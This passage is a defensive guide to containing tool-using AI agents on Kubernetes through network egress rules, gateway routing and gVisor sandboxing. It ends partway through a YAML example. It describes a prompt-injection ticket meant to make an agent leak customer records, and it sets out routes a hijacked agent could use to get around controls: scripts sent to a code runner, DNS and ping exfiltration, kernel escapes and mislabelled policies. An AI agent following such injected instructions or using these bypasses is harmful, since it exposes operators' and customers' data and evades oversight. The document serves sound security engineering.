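# Network Egress Policy and gVisor Sandboxing as Containment for AI Agents That Use Tools

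## How an agent reaches its tools, and what containment assumes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, calls tools and reads the results in a loop. Someone who controls part of what the agent reads can sometimes take over what it does, and an agent that writes and runs code can do damage even without an attacker. Containment limits in advance what the program can read, change or contact, whatever the model chooses. Everything a compromised agent could reach in these ways is its blast radius. On Kubernetes, which runs software across a group of machines, operators have two main containment mechanisms. Network rules restrict where a program may connect, and a sandbox such as gVisor isolates a program from the host machine's operating system.

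### The loop, the tools and the gateway

Suppose an agent answers support tickets for a software company. The language model normally runs elsewhere, and the agent program reaches it at a network address called the model endpoint. The program sends the model the operator's instructions, the task and a list of tools, all as text. When the model's reply names a tool and its arguments, the program calls the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies with an answer instead of another tool call.

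*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) identifies three properties of this loop that matter for security. Tool results go back into the text, so any tool's output can influence the next call. The agent picks its tools and arguments at run time, so nobody can review its behaviour beforehand as they would ordinary code. Agents also increasingly keep memory between sessions, so bad text can outlast the task that introduced it.

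A tool server is a service that performs actions for agents, such as querying a database or running code. Agents commonly find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). They mainly use two requests. `tools/list` returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments, and `tools/call` invokes a tool. The MCP tools specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them without a person choosing each one.

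Since the July 2026 release, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced as a move to a stateless protocol, every request stands alone and needs no session. Over HTTP it also has to carry its method and the name of the tool in headers. Cut down to the parts that matter here, a call to fetch a ticket looks like this:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_ticket

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_ticket", "arguments": {"id": "4711"}}}
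```

A gateway sits between agents and tool servers, and checks, forwards and logs the tool calls that pass through it. It can read the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers and route or refuse a call without parsing the body. If the agent can open its own connection to the database, however, it can bypass the gateway's rules about the database tool.

### Instructions that arrive as data

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. For example, a customer might file a ticket that tells the agent to fetch the last hundred customer records before replying and paste them into its answer. The agent retrieves the ticket through a legitimate call, and the ticket's text enters the same stream as the operator's instructions. The agent may then follow the customer's instructions because models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data.

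In *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, NVIDIA's AI Red Team names injection through ingested content as the primary threat to coding agents. It lists malicious repositories, pull requests, git histories and MCP responses among the routes. Tool descriptions are another route, since the model reads them to decide which tool to call. A server whose descriptions were harmless when an operator approved it can change them later.

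One defence is to ask a person for approval. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. But NVIDIA's team points out that people who approve actions all day get used to it and start approving them unread. Approval seems worth having for rare and expensive actions, but it is a weak safeguard for an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day.

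Checks inside the agent program can inspect a tool call before it runs, but they can't monitor what a script does once the call has started it. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Agents also run code as a normal part of their work. A Kubernetes post on agent workloads describes agents as needing a scratchpad where they can write and run code that is often untrusted.

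### The parts of Kubernetes that matter here

Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes a cluster as a control plane and a set of worker machines called nodes. The smallest unit that Kubernetes runs on a node is a pod, which holds one or more containers. A container is a packaged program with its own view of the file system. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, each pod has its own IP address, which its containers share, and they can reach one another over localhost. A pod stays on its node until it finishes, the node fails, or something removes the pod. By default any node may run any pod, so an agent can easily end up on the same machine as unrelated software.

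A namespace is a named group of objects in a cluster, such as `agents` or `payments`. Many security settings apply to one namespace at a time, but a namespace does not block traffic by itself. A label is a key-value pair that an operator attaches to an object, such as `app: agent`. Rules select pods and namespaces by their labels, so a mistyped label can leave a pod outside the rule meant for it.

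People and programs read and change the cluster through the API server, which can start pods, delete them and return stored passwords. A pod identifies itself to the API server with a service account token. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that every namespace has a default service account, and that a pod receives this account and its credentials unless its definition names another. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* gives the token's file path as `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`. Any code in the container that can read this file can use the token.

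What an attacker can do with a stolen token depends on the account's permissions. The API server checks the token's signature, expiry and intended audience, and whether the objects it refers to still exist. It then checks separately whether the account may do what it asks. In a cluster with role-based access control, Kubernetes gives a default account almost no permissions, so its token is of little use to an attacker. A token for an account that may read every secret in a namespace would let the attacker read those secrets too. An agent that never calls the API server doesn't need a token, and setting `automountServiceAccountToken: false` stops Kubernetes from placing one in the pod.

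Cloud platforms add another source of credentials, a metadata service that nodes can reach over the network. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster* warns that pods can also reach it by default. The service may return the node's cloud credentials or those of the kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages pods on each node. An attacker can use either to gain further access to the cluster or the cloud account. Restricting the permissions of the pod's service account doesn't prevent this, because the credentials belong to the node.

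### Granting the attacker the agent

Better models, careful instructions and input filters all make injection less likely to work, but operators can't put a reliable number on the remaining risk because attackers search for inputs that get through. Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that the injection has already succeeded ("we grant the attacker the agent"), and the rest of containment depends on this assumption. The useful question is then which limits still hold once an attacker controls the agent.

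The paper considers an operations agent on a Kubernetes cluster and describes five ways it could cause harm. An outsider plants text that the agent will read, such as a log line or a ticket. A tool server becomes malicious or is compromised. The agent writes and runs code that an attacker has influenced. An insider with few privileges uses the agent to do what they could not do themselves. The model makes a harmful mistake without any adversary involved. The same limits help in all five cases, which is a good practical reason to make the assumption even if one thinks attacks are rare.

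"Controlled by an attacker" covers two situations. In the first, the attacker steers the model but the agent program still works as written, so the attacker can only make tool calls that the program supports. In the second, which is worse, the attacker runs their own code in the agent's pod and can try to reach any network address, read any file the container can read, and ignore the program's checks. An injected ticket produces the first situation directly and may lead to the second if the agent runs scripts in its own pod. Containment has to be designed for the second situation, so the paper's list of untrusted things includes the agent process as well as the model, its context, retrieved content and generated code.

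Containment depends on trusted components to enforce its limits. Podala Narasimha trusts the Kubernetes control plane, the policy engines, the gateway and the identity provider, but trusts the node's kernel and container runtime only as far as the pod's chosen isolation justifies. That qualification is important, as the next part shows. The gateway also deserves some suspicion because it handles traffic from the agent all day and has a route to every tool server, so a flaw in it would undo much of the design.

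The paper is a reference design by a single independent researcher, and it reports no measurements, such as attack success rates, added latency or costs. Its evaluation consists of a table matching threats to controls, based on the author's own assessment, and four attacks worked through on paper. It reports no red-team exercise against the policies it prints and leaves experiments to test them for future work. It is a good source for what to assume and which controls to consider, but it provides no evidence of how often those controls stop a real attack.

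Assuming the worst also makes an agent less useful. An agent with no route to the internet can't look up documentation, and one that waits for approval repairs an outage more slowly. An operator who thinks injection is unlikely may find these restrictions excessive for an agent with access to nothing sensitive, but they are much harder to object to for an agent that can query a customer database.

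### Two ways out of a pod

Code in a pod has two quite separate ways of affecting things outside it.

According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, all pods in a cluster may communicate with each other by default. An attacker running code in the agent's pod can therefore look up another service by name, connect to it without exploiting a software flaw, and send it requests. Operators can restrict which connections the pod may open by defining rules in Kubernetes NetworkPolicy objects.

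An attack can also go through the kernel. Containers are ordinary processes, and all the containers on a node make their system calls (requests to open a file, start a process, or send a packet) to the same host kernel. If one of those calls can trigger a flaw in the kernel, an attacker may escape the container and gain access to the host's processes and files. gVisor addresses this risk by answering a container's system calls with its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary process.

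Closing only the network path limits the agent's pod to the gateway and little else, but the pod still shares the host kernel. A script that escapes the pod by exploiting a kernel flaw runs on the node, where the pod's network rules don't apply. According to Kubernetes' guidance on shared clusters, a skilled attacker could then use the permissions of the kubelet or of other pods on the node to move to workloads elsewhere in the cluster.

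Closing only the kernel path leaves the attacker an even easier route. The script cannot break out of the sandbox, but it doesn't need to, because connecting to the payments service is a normal request that a sandbox with networking is designed to handle. The sandbox protects the machine underneath the pod but doesn't judge whether the pod's connections are safe.

This is why AWS's *Tenant Isolation* pairs strict network policies with pod sandboxing for clusters where tenants run untrusted code. NVIDIA's team also treats them as separate controls, but it makes limits on outgoing connections mandatory and only recommends a separate kernel through virtualization. That ranking makes sense because an escape needs a working exploit, while data can leave over an open network without one. But NVIDIA's guidance is for coding agents, which often run on a developer's own machine. On a shared node,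 an escape also exposes other people's pods, so escapes through the kernel deserve more attention.

Even with both paths closed, the agent can still make the calls its job requires. If a tool server normally queries customer records for the agent, it will still do so after the agent is hijacked, unless something checks the call. The damage a hijacked agent can do therefore includes whatever it can do through the services it is allowed to reach.

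### The example cluster

The support agent runs in a pod with the label `app: agent`, in the namespace `agents`. Around it are 14 items that an attacker might want to reach:

| Item | What it does | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | Turns service names into addresses | `kube-system` namespace |
| Gateway | Checks, forwards and logs tool calls | `gateway` namespace |
| Model endpoint | Runs the language model | Private address outside the cluster |
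| Tickets server | Reads and answers support tickets | `tools` namespace |
| Documents server | Searches internal documents | `tools` namespace |
| Database server | Queries customer records | `tools` namespace |
| Code runner | Runs scripts that the agent writes | `tools` namespace |
| Tickets store | Holds the tickets | `data` namespace |
| Documents store | Holds the documents | `data` namespace |
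| Customer database | Holds the customer records | `data` namespace |
| Kubernetes API server | Reads and changes the cluster | Control plane |
| Metadata service | Can hand out the node's credentials | Cloud address reachable from each node |
| Payments service | Charges customers; unrelated to the agent | `payments` namespace |
| Rest of the internet | Includes any machine the attacker owns | Outside the cluster |

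All four tool servers are remote services in their own pods. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture description, MCP also allows a tool server to run as a local process, but no network rule or gateway would separate the agent from a tool server inside the agent's pod.

Three assumptions simplify the example, and any of them may well be false in a real cluster. One is that the resolver answers only queries for names inside the cluster. A resolver that forwards other queries to the internet lets an attacker send data out by putting it in the names being looked up, so NVIDIA's guidance recommends restricting DNS to trusted resolvers.

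The model endpoint has a fixed private address, so the agent can find it without looking up an external name. The endpoint only returns text and does not contact other systems on the agent's behalf. A hosted model with built-in web search would not fit that description. Whatever the agent sends to the endpoint still reaches the model's provider, which Podala Narasimha counts among the remaining risks.

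The tickets, documents and database servers each use only their own store. The code runner has no store and runs whatever script the agent sends, so how much it extends the attacker's reach depends on where the script can connect and what separates the script from the node's kernel.

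## Making the gateway the only permitted route

Without network rules, the support agent's pod can connect to all 14 destinations around it. A few NetworkPolicy objects can reduce these to three: the DNS resolver, the gateway and the model endpoint. A few more stop other pods from bypassing the gateway to reach the tool servers.

### How Kubernetes evaluates a policy

A NetworkPolicy belongs to one namespace and lists the connections that selected pods may open or receive. Its `podSelector` picks pods in that namespace by label, and an empty selector picks all of them. Its `policyTypes` field sets whether the policy covers egress (connections a pod opens), ingress (connections it receives) or both. The rules list the permitted ports and peers, which can be pods, whole namespaces or ranges of IP addresses. Kubernetes only stores these objects, so the network plugin, which connects pods to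 each other, has to enforce them.

According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, all of a pod's inbound or outbound traffic is allowed until a policy selects the pod for that direction. After that, the only connections allowed in that direction are those that at least one of the pod's policies permits. If one policy permits the gateway and another permits the resolver, the pod may connect to both, regardless of the policies' order.

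NetworkPolicy has no deny rule. To block a destination, an operator has to select the pod with a policy and leave the destination out of every policy that applies to that pod. A single policy that allows all traffic in one direction therefore cancels every restriction on the pod in that direction, and adding another NetworkPolicy cannot restore them.

A network policy that allows a connection also allows replies on it, so the gateway's replies to the agent need no separate rule. For the same reason, a pod with no egress permission can still send data to anything that connects to it.

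A connection between two pods needs permission at both ends:

```
A connection from pod S to pod D on port P can succeed if

  no policy selects S for egress,
  or a policy that does permits D on port P

and

  no policy selects D for ingress,
  or a policy that does permits S on port P
```

The model endpoint is not a pod, so no NetworkPolicy selects it and only the condition on the sender applies.

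### Closing and reopening the agent's connections

The first policy denies everything to every pod in the `agents` namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: default-deny
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress, Egress]
```

The default-deny policy works because it selects pods and permits nothing. An empty selector is safer here than `app: agent` because an agent's pod with a mistyped label ends up with no network access instead of unrestricted access.

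If an operator leaves out the `policyTypes` line, Kubernetes assumes `Ingress` and adds `Egress` only when the policy contains egress rules. A policy meant to deny all egress contains none, so without that line it would block incoming connections and leave outgoing ones open.

Podala Narasimha also starts by denying both ingress and egress. Blocking ingress matters even for an agent that has no clients, because an attacker who controls another pod with internet access could connect to the agent's pod and collect stolen data as replies. The example agent fetches its tickets through the gateway, so nothing needs to connect to it.

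| From | Can open connections to |
|---|---|
| Agent | None of the 14 items |
| Gateway, tool servers, payments service | All the other items |

The agent is now useless. It can't even look up the gateway's name, since denying all egress also blocks DNS. A further policy permits the three destinations it needs (the `apiVersion` and `kind` lines are the same in every NetworkPolicy and are omitted from here on):

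```yaml
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: agents
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: agent}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:                      # DNS resolver
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
    ports:
    - {protocol: UDP, port: 53}
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 53}
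  - to:                      # gateway
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
  - to:                      # model endpoint
    - ipBlock: {cidr: 10.20.0.5/32}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 443}
```

NetworkPolicy cannot select a namespace by name, so the rules use `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, an immutable label that the control plane sets on every namespace. It cannot select a Kubernetes Service (a stable name and address for a group of pods) by name either, so the gateway rule selects pods by label.

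The `/32` in the last rule limits it to one address. Kubernetes recommends address rules only for destinations outside the cluster, since pods' addresses change. The agent should call the model endpoint's address directly. If an operator puts a Service in front of the endpoint, the address rule may not apply, depending on whether the plugin rewrites the destination before or after checking the policy. A public endpoint whose addresses change would need a rule by domain name instead.

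| From | Can open connections to |
|---|---|
| Agent | Resolver, gateway, model endpoint |
| Gateway, tool servers, payments service | All the other items |

Podala Narasimha's design deliberately omits the API server from the agent's list, so the agent has no route to it. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the necessary credentials and carry out any action on the cluster. An attacker who found a service account token in the agent's pod could not use it from there.

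### The tool servers and their stores

The agent can no longer connect to the database server directly, but it can still get around the gateway's rules. It sends a script to the code runner, which is a permitted tool call, and the script connects to the database server from inside the `tools` namespace. The next policy prevents this by letting the tool servers accept connections only from the gateway:

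```yaml
metadata:
  name: only-from-gateway
  namespace: tools
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: gateway}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 8080}
```

| From | Can open connections to |
|---|---|
| Agent | Resolver, gateway, model endpoint |
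| Gateway | All the other items |
| Tool servers | All the other items except one another |
| Payments service | All the other items except the tool servers |

A script in the code runner can still skip the database server and go straight to the customer database, or send data to the internet. So the `tools` namespace also needs a policy that denies egress by default, followed by one exception for each server that has a store. These are the two policies for the database server:

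```yaml
metadata:
  name: default-deny-egress
  namespace: tools
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
---
metadata:
  name: database-server-egress
  namespace: tools
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: database-server}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: data}
      podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: customer-database}
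    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 5432}
```

The tickets and documents servers get the same kind of exception for their own stores. All three servers also need the resolver rule from the agent's policy to look up their stores by name.

The code runner gets no exception, not even for DNS. It can still do its job because the gateway opens a connection and sends the script, and the code runner returns the output as a reply. Any data the script sends out has to go back through the gateway as output.

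The stores need ingress rules as well, or the payments service could still open a connection to the customer database:

```yaml
metadata:
  name: customer-database-ingress
  namespace: data
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels: {app: customer-database}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: tools}
      podSelector:
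        matchLabels: {app: database-server}
    ports:
    - {protocol: TCP, port: 5432}
```

The other two stores get matching policies. The gateway still has open access to the internet, the metadata service and the API server, none of which it needs. A policy in the `gateway` namespace restricts its egress to the resolver and the four tool servers, and its ingress to the agent.

| From | Can open connections to |
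|---|---|
| Agent | Resolver, gateway, model endpoint |
| Gateway | Resolver, the four tool servers |
| Tickets server | Resolver, tickets store |
| Documents server | Resolver, documents store |
| Database server | Resolver, customer database |
| Code runner | Nothing |
| Payments service | Resolver, model endpoint, API server, metadata service, internet |

No policy selects the payments service, so it keeps every connection that the other end still accepts.

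### Why one end is not enough

The agent's egress rule and the tool servers' ingress rule are both necessary, although either one alone keeps the agent from connecting to the database server. Without the ingress rule, any other pod in the cluster, including the code runner and any pod deployed later, can call the tool servers without going through the gateway. The egress rule is needed because the ingress rule only stops the agent from bypassing the gateway to call tools, and doesn't stop it from sending what it has learned to any machine on the internet.

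Having both also limits the damage when someone makes a mistake. If a colleague debugging the agent adds a policy to `agents` that permits all egress, the agent can reach the internet, the metadata service and the payments service. It still can't connect to the customer database or call the database tool without going through the gateway, because those pods don't accept connections from it. If the colleague opens ingress to `tools` instead, the agent gains no new access, because its own policy still lists only three destinations.

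The two rules are not fully independent. The same plugin enforces both, so a failure of the plugin can remove both at once.

### What one dash changes

In the policy for the customer database, the namespace and the pod label belong to a single entry under `from`. An extra dash turns them into two entries:

```yaml
  - from:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: tools}
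    - podSelector:
        matchLabels: {app: database-server}
```

Without the dash before `podSelector`, the rule admits pods that are in `tools` and have the label `app: database-server`. With the dash, the rule admits every pod in `tools`, and also any pod in `data` (the policy's own namespace) that has the label. The database would then accept connections from the code runner.

Both versions are valid policies that an operator might want, so Kubernetes accepts either one. Nobody would notice the mistake in normal use, since the database server can connect in both cases. In the finished example cluster, the code runner still couldn't exploit the mistake because it has no egress. Without that restriction, every script the agent writes would have a direct path to the customer database. The Kubernetes documentation recommends running `kubectl describe` on a policy when in doubt, to see how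 Kubernetes has interpreted it.

### Blocking a route and redirecting traffic

The Kubernetes documentation seems to rule this design out. As of version 1.36, it lists "Forcing internal cluster traffic to go through a common gateway" among the things NetworkPolicy cannot do, and suggests using a service mesh (a layer of proxies that carries traffic between services) or another proxy instead.

NetworkPolicy blocks every route except the one to the gateway, but it does not redirect traffic there. If the agent tries to connect to the database server, the network plugin refuses the connection rather than rewriting the destination and delivering the request to the gateway. Someone still has to configure the agent's MCP client with the gateway's address.

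Inerciatech's *Networking AI Agents on Kubernetes (1)* uses the same arrangement for calls to language models. Agents call a gateway at an address inside the cluster, using an ordinary client library, and only the gateway's pods have egress to the model providers. An agent configured to call a provider directly gets an error.

An error is enough for containment, because a forgotten setting breaks the agent visibly without bypassing the gateway's rules. A mesh that redirects traffic is more practical when an operator has dozens of agents, or agents whose settings nobody can change, because it doesn't depend on each client having the right address. But it also adds proxies that someone has to run and secure. For one agent with one client to configure, NetworkPolicy seems simpler.

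Removing every other route makes the gateway a single point of failure. Inerciatech considers availability the critical risk of a model gateway and recommends running several copies, with health checks and circuit breakers, which stop sending requests to a provider that keeps failing. The same applies to the tool gateway. A hijacked agent could exploit an emergency rule that lets agents reach the tool servers directly during an outage.

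NetworkPolicy filters traffic by address and port, so it can't distinguish a harmless tool call from a harmful one. The gateway has to allow or deny access to individual tools. Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes subproject, is developing a standard way to write these permissions.

### Where the policies stop working

The final connection table assumes that the cluster enforces every rule as written. Kubernetes' documentation describes several situations in which this is false.

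#### Plugins that ignore policies

A NetworkPolicy has no effect if the cluster's network plugin doesn't implement it. ClickHouse's *Políticas de red*, which documents optional policies for running the ClickHouse database on Kubernetes, points out that Kubernetes still creates the policy objects and returns no error. All the example policies could therefore be in place while the agent can still connect anywhere. The operator can detect this only by attempting a connection from inside a pod.

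Even a plugin that enforces policies may let some traffic through. Kubernetes guarantees that a deny-all policy blocks TCP, UDP and SCTP, which carry nearly all application traffic. It doesn't define what happens to other protocols, such as ICMP, which `ping` uses. Some plugins may therefore let a pod under a deny-all policy ping a machine on the internet, and an attacker can put data into ping packets. Operators who want to prevent data from leaving the cluster should check whether their plugin blocks ICMP.

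NetworkPolicy cannot log the connections it blocks. If an agent suddenly tries addresses it has never used, that is a useful warning sign, but the operator will see it only if the network plugin has its own logging.

#### Pods on the host's network

A pod with `hostNetwork: true` uses its node's network address instead of getting its own. Kubernetes doesn't define how network policies apply to such pods. In the most common implementation, the network plugin can't distinguish their traffic from the node's, so it ignores these pods when it matches pod and namespace selectors. None of the policies in the `agents` namespace would then apply to an agent in such a pod.

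If the gateway ran on the host's network, the tool servers' rule for `app: gateway` would also typically fail to match it. The operator would then have to permit the node's address, which would admit everything else that uses the node's network.

Podala Narasimha closes this gap by enforcing Kubernetes' restricted Pod Security Standard in the namespaces that hold agents and sandboxes. Under that standard, Kubernetes rejects privileged pods and pods configured to use the host's network or mount the host's files.

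#### Traffic from the pod's own node

A NetworkPolicy cannot block connections to a pod from the node it runs on. If the database server and the agent share a node, an attacker who breaks out of the agent's container can connect to the database server from the node, even though the server's ingress rule allows only the gateway. Placing agents on separate nodes from the tool servers would remove this route.

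The exception also works in the other direction, so the agent's pod can connect to services that listen on its own node, and those services need to check credentials themselves. The example policies block the metadata service when its address is outside the node, but the exception could leave it open if a cloud provider serves metadata through a process on each node.

#### Policies that change while pods are running

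Kubernetes does not guarantee that a new network policy closes connections that are already open; the behavior depends on the network plugin. This matters most during an incident. If an operator sees the agent sending out customer records and adds a policy to cut it off, the transfer may continue on the open connection.

Podala Narasimha's emergency procedure applies a quarantine policy, revokes the agent's identity, ends its sessions at the gateway and scales it down to zero pods. Removing the pods closes any connections that are still open.

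A network plugin takes time to process a new policy, and the Kubernetes API doesn't show when it has finished. A pod created in the meantime may start unprotected, so it is safer to create the policies well before the first agent. Once the plugin has processed a policy, it must isolate new pods before any of their containers start, but the connections the policy permits may take slightly longer to work. Because a new agent may briefly have no network access, Kubernetes suggests using an init container, which runs before the main program and can wait until the gateway responds.

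#### Who may edit labels and policies

Because permissions only add up, anyone who may create a NetworkPolicy in `agents` can give the agent access to the whole internet with a few lines. The existing policies can stay unchanged, and they will still look correct to anyone who reads them one at a time. An agent that manages the cluster could do this itself if its credentials let it create policies in its own namespace.

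Labels give the same kind of power less visibly. The tool servers accept calls from any pod in the `gateway` namespace with the label `app: gateway`, so anyone who can create pods there can call every tool without the gateway's checks. Namespace labels can be worse, because ClickHouse's policy for its metrics port admits every namespace labeled `metrics: enabled`, and anyone allowed to label a namespace can give it access to that port. The example policies avoid this by selecting namespaces only by the label that nobody can change.

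An operator can limit these permissions to a small team, but application teams often have good reasons to write policies for their own namespaces. They need a way to do so without being able to undo the restrictions on the agent.

### Rules that a namespace cannot override

ClusterNetworkPolicy is a newer object that applies across the whole cluster and takes precedence over the policies a namespace's own team writes. The Kubernetes project's Network Policy API group first published two objects, AdminNetworkPolicy for mandatory rules and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy for defaults. In its *API update for v1alpha2* (2025), the group merged them into ClusterNetworkPolicy because users needed several default policies, where the old design permitted only one, and because having two objects brought more burden than value.

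A `tier` field now makes the distinction. Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* gives the order of evaluation:

1. The plugin checks ClusterNetworkPolicy objects in the `Admin` tier, starting with the lowest priority number, and reads the rules in each from top to bottom. The first rule that matches a connection decides. `Accept` permits the connection and `Deny` blocks it, and in both cases evaluation ends. `Pass` hands the connection on to the next stage.
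2. If no rule in the `Admin` tier has settled the matter, ordinary NetworkPolicy objects apply.
3. Rules in the `Baseline` tier come last and serve as defaults.

Google Cloud says that any connection no NetworkPolicy permits moves on to the `Baseline` tier. Under Kubernetes' rules, that should be true only for pods that no NetworkPolicy selects, because a selected pod may open or receive only the connections its policies allow.

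For the example cluster, an administrator could set an outer limit on the `agents` namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agents-outer-limit
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 10
  subject:
    namespaces:
      matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agents}
  egress:
  - name: needed-destinations
    action: Pass
    to:
    - pods:
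        podSelector:
          matchLabels: {k8s-app: kube-dns}
        namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system}
    - pods:
        podSelector:
          matchLabels: {app: gateway}
        namespaceSelector:
          matchLabels: {kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway}
    - networks: [10.20.0.5/32]
  - name: everything-else
    action: Deny
    to:
    - namespaces: {}
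    - networks: [0.0.0.0/0]
```

If the careless colleague now adds a NetworkPolicy that permits all egress from `agents`, the agent's pod still can't connect to the internet or the payments service. The `Deny` rule has already refused those connections before the plugin considers the new policy. (A cluster that also uses IPv6 would need to deny `::/0` as well.)

`Pass` is a better choice than `Accept` for the three needed destinations. `Accept` would end the evaluation, and every pod in the namespace could reach them on any port, whatever the NetworkPolicy objects permit. With `Pass`, the team can still use NetworkPolicy to restrict its agents further but can't loosen the outer limit. Rule order also matters, unlike in NetworkPolicy, because the `Deny` rule would block everything if it came first.

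The software is usable but young. Seetharaman (2026) announced the release, which includes ClusterNetworkPolicy, on 2 June 2026 in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released*. The object was still in alpha, and the group was aiming for beta around KubeCon North America in November. Until an object reaches beta, a later release may change it incompatibly or remove it (Network Policy API, *Versioning*).

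Support has nevertheless spread quickly. Seetharaman lists a reference implementation and the plugins Calico and Kube-OVN. The widely used plugin Cilium added support in July (Vibert and Chaiehloudj, 2026, *Cilium 1.20*). Mitchell reported on 11 August that Google Kubernetes Engine offers it in preview from version 1.36 (2026, *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*). Google Cloud also requires its own networking layer, Dataplane V2.

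These implementations are not interchangeable. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, has an object with the same name and the same two tiers, but it belongs to Amazon's own API group, `networking.k8s.aws/v1alpha1`, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network policy capabilities*. An administrator who moves the policy above to EKS has to rewrite at least its header. The limits on rules also differ. The June release lowered the maximum per policy from 100 to 25, while Google Cloud allows 100 in each direction.

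Upgrades carry a more serious risk. According to Tigera's *What's New in Calico v3.32*, that version no longer enforces AdminNetworkPolicy or BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy, and administrators have to migrate before upgrading. A cluster that still relies on either object for its outer limit on egress would lose that limit in a seemingly routine upgrade.

Administrators who don't want to depend on ClusterNetworkPolicy while it is in alpha can use the cluster-wide policies that Calico and Cilium have long had. These do a similar job but tie the cluster to one plugin. If a cluster already runs either plugin and its administrators don't plan to change it, these policies are probably the safer choice until ClusterNetworkPolicy reaches beta.

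Cluster-wide rules solve the problem of who may edit policies, but not that of pods on the host's network. According to the Network Policy API reference documentation, the selectors for permitted or denied pods exclude pods on the host's network. Support for selecting nodes as destinations is still experimental. The `agents` namespace therefore also needs the Pod Security Standard that forbids host-network pods.

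## Controlling connections that leave the cluster

The agent in the example cluster needs to reach only one destination outside the cluster, the model endpoint, which has a fixed private address. Suppose the company switches to a hosted model at `models.example.com` and also wants the code runner to install Python packages from a public registry. A NetworkPolicy can identify these destinations only by IP address, and their providers can change those addresses at any time.

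AWS describes two ways operators cope with this. They can maintain a list of individual addresses, which keeps going out of date, or permit a broad range, which often conflicts with the company's own security rules. The broad range is worse for containment because a cloud provider may rent other addresses in it to an attacker, whereas an outdated list only breaks the agent.

### What each kind of filter can see

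Filters on outgoing traffic differ mainly in how much of a connection they read:

| What the filter reads | What it can tell apart | What it relies on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Different machines, and services on different ports | An up-to-date list of addresses | Which site a shared address is serving |
| Domain name, through DNS lookups | Names with different addresses | Correct DNS answers | Which site a shared address is serving |
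| Site name in the TLS handshake | Sites that share an address | The client giving the site's real name | What the client does on that site |
| The whole decrypted request | Hosts, paths and methods | A proxy that can read everything, including passwords | Stolen data inside a permitted request |

A rule based on a fully qualified domain name (FQDN), a complete name such as `www.example.com`, is easier to maintain than a list of IP addresses, but the filter behind it still works on addresses. It reads the answers to DNS lookups and updates its list automatically. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* explains that a rule permitting `compute.googleapis.com` also lets the pod use Google's other cloud APIs, because they share a range of addresses. Many unrelated websites also share addresses through content delivery networks, so a rule that permits one site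 may also let the pod reach an attacker's site at the same address.

HTTPS connections begin with a TLS handshake, in which the client normally sends the site's name unencrypted so that a server with many sites can choose the right certificate. A proxy can check this name without decrypting anything. Since a hijacked agent can send any name, the proxy should look up the name's address itself and connect there. An agent can still get around this check because some shared servers accept one name in the handshake and then serve a different site over the encrypted connection. Clients can also hide the name with a newer TLS extension, Encrypted Client Hello, so a strict proxy has to refuse connections whose real name it can't read.

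A proxy has to decrypt a request to read all of it. The operator creates a certificate authority and configures the pod to trust it. When the pod connects to a site, the proxy presents its own certificate for that site, reads the request, and forwards it over a separate connection to the real site. Rules can then distinguish a download from an upload on the same host. Microsoft gives the example of a payment gateway that accepts only `POST` requests to `/process-payment`.

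This can be worth the trouble for cloud storage. AWS's *Use Network Policies with EKS Auto Mode* recommends permitting `s3.us-west-2.amazonaws.com` instead of everything under `amazonaws.com`. The narrower rule is better, but other AWS customers' storage is also reachable through that hostname. A hijacked agent could upload customer records to an attacker's storage, and a hostname rule would allow it. Checking the request's path would reveal whose storage it was.

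Decrypting traffic makes the proxy an attractive target. It handles every password and API key that the pods send, and anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate any website to the pods. Decryption seems justified for a code runner that downloads from public hosts, but it is harder to justify for an agent with one external destination, particularly if the operator can restrict that destination another way. For example, Podala Narasimha points to Google's VPC Service Controls, which limit where data can go among Google's APIs even when the caller has valid credentials.

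### From a lookup to a permitted address

On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), this policy permits the hosted model:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.gke.io/v1alpha1
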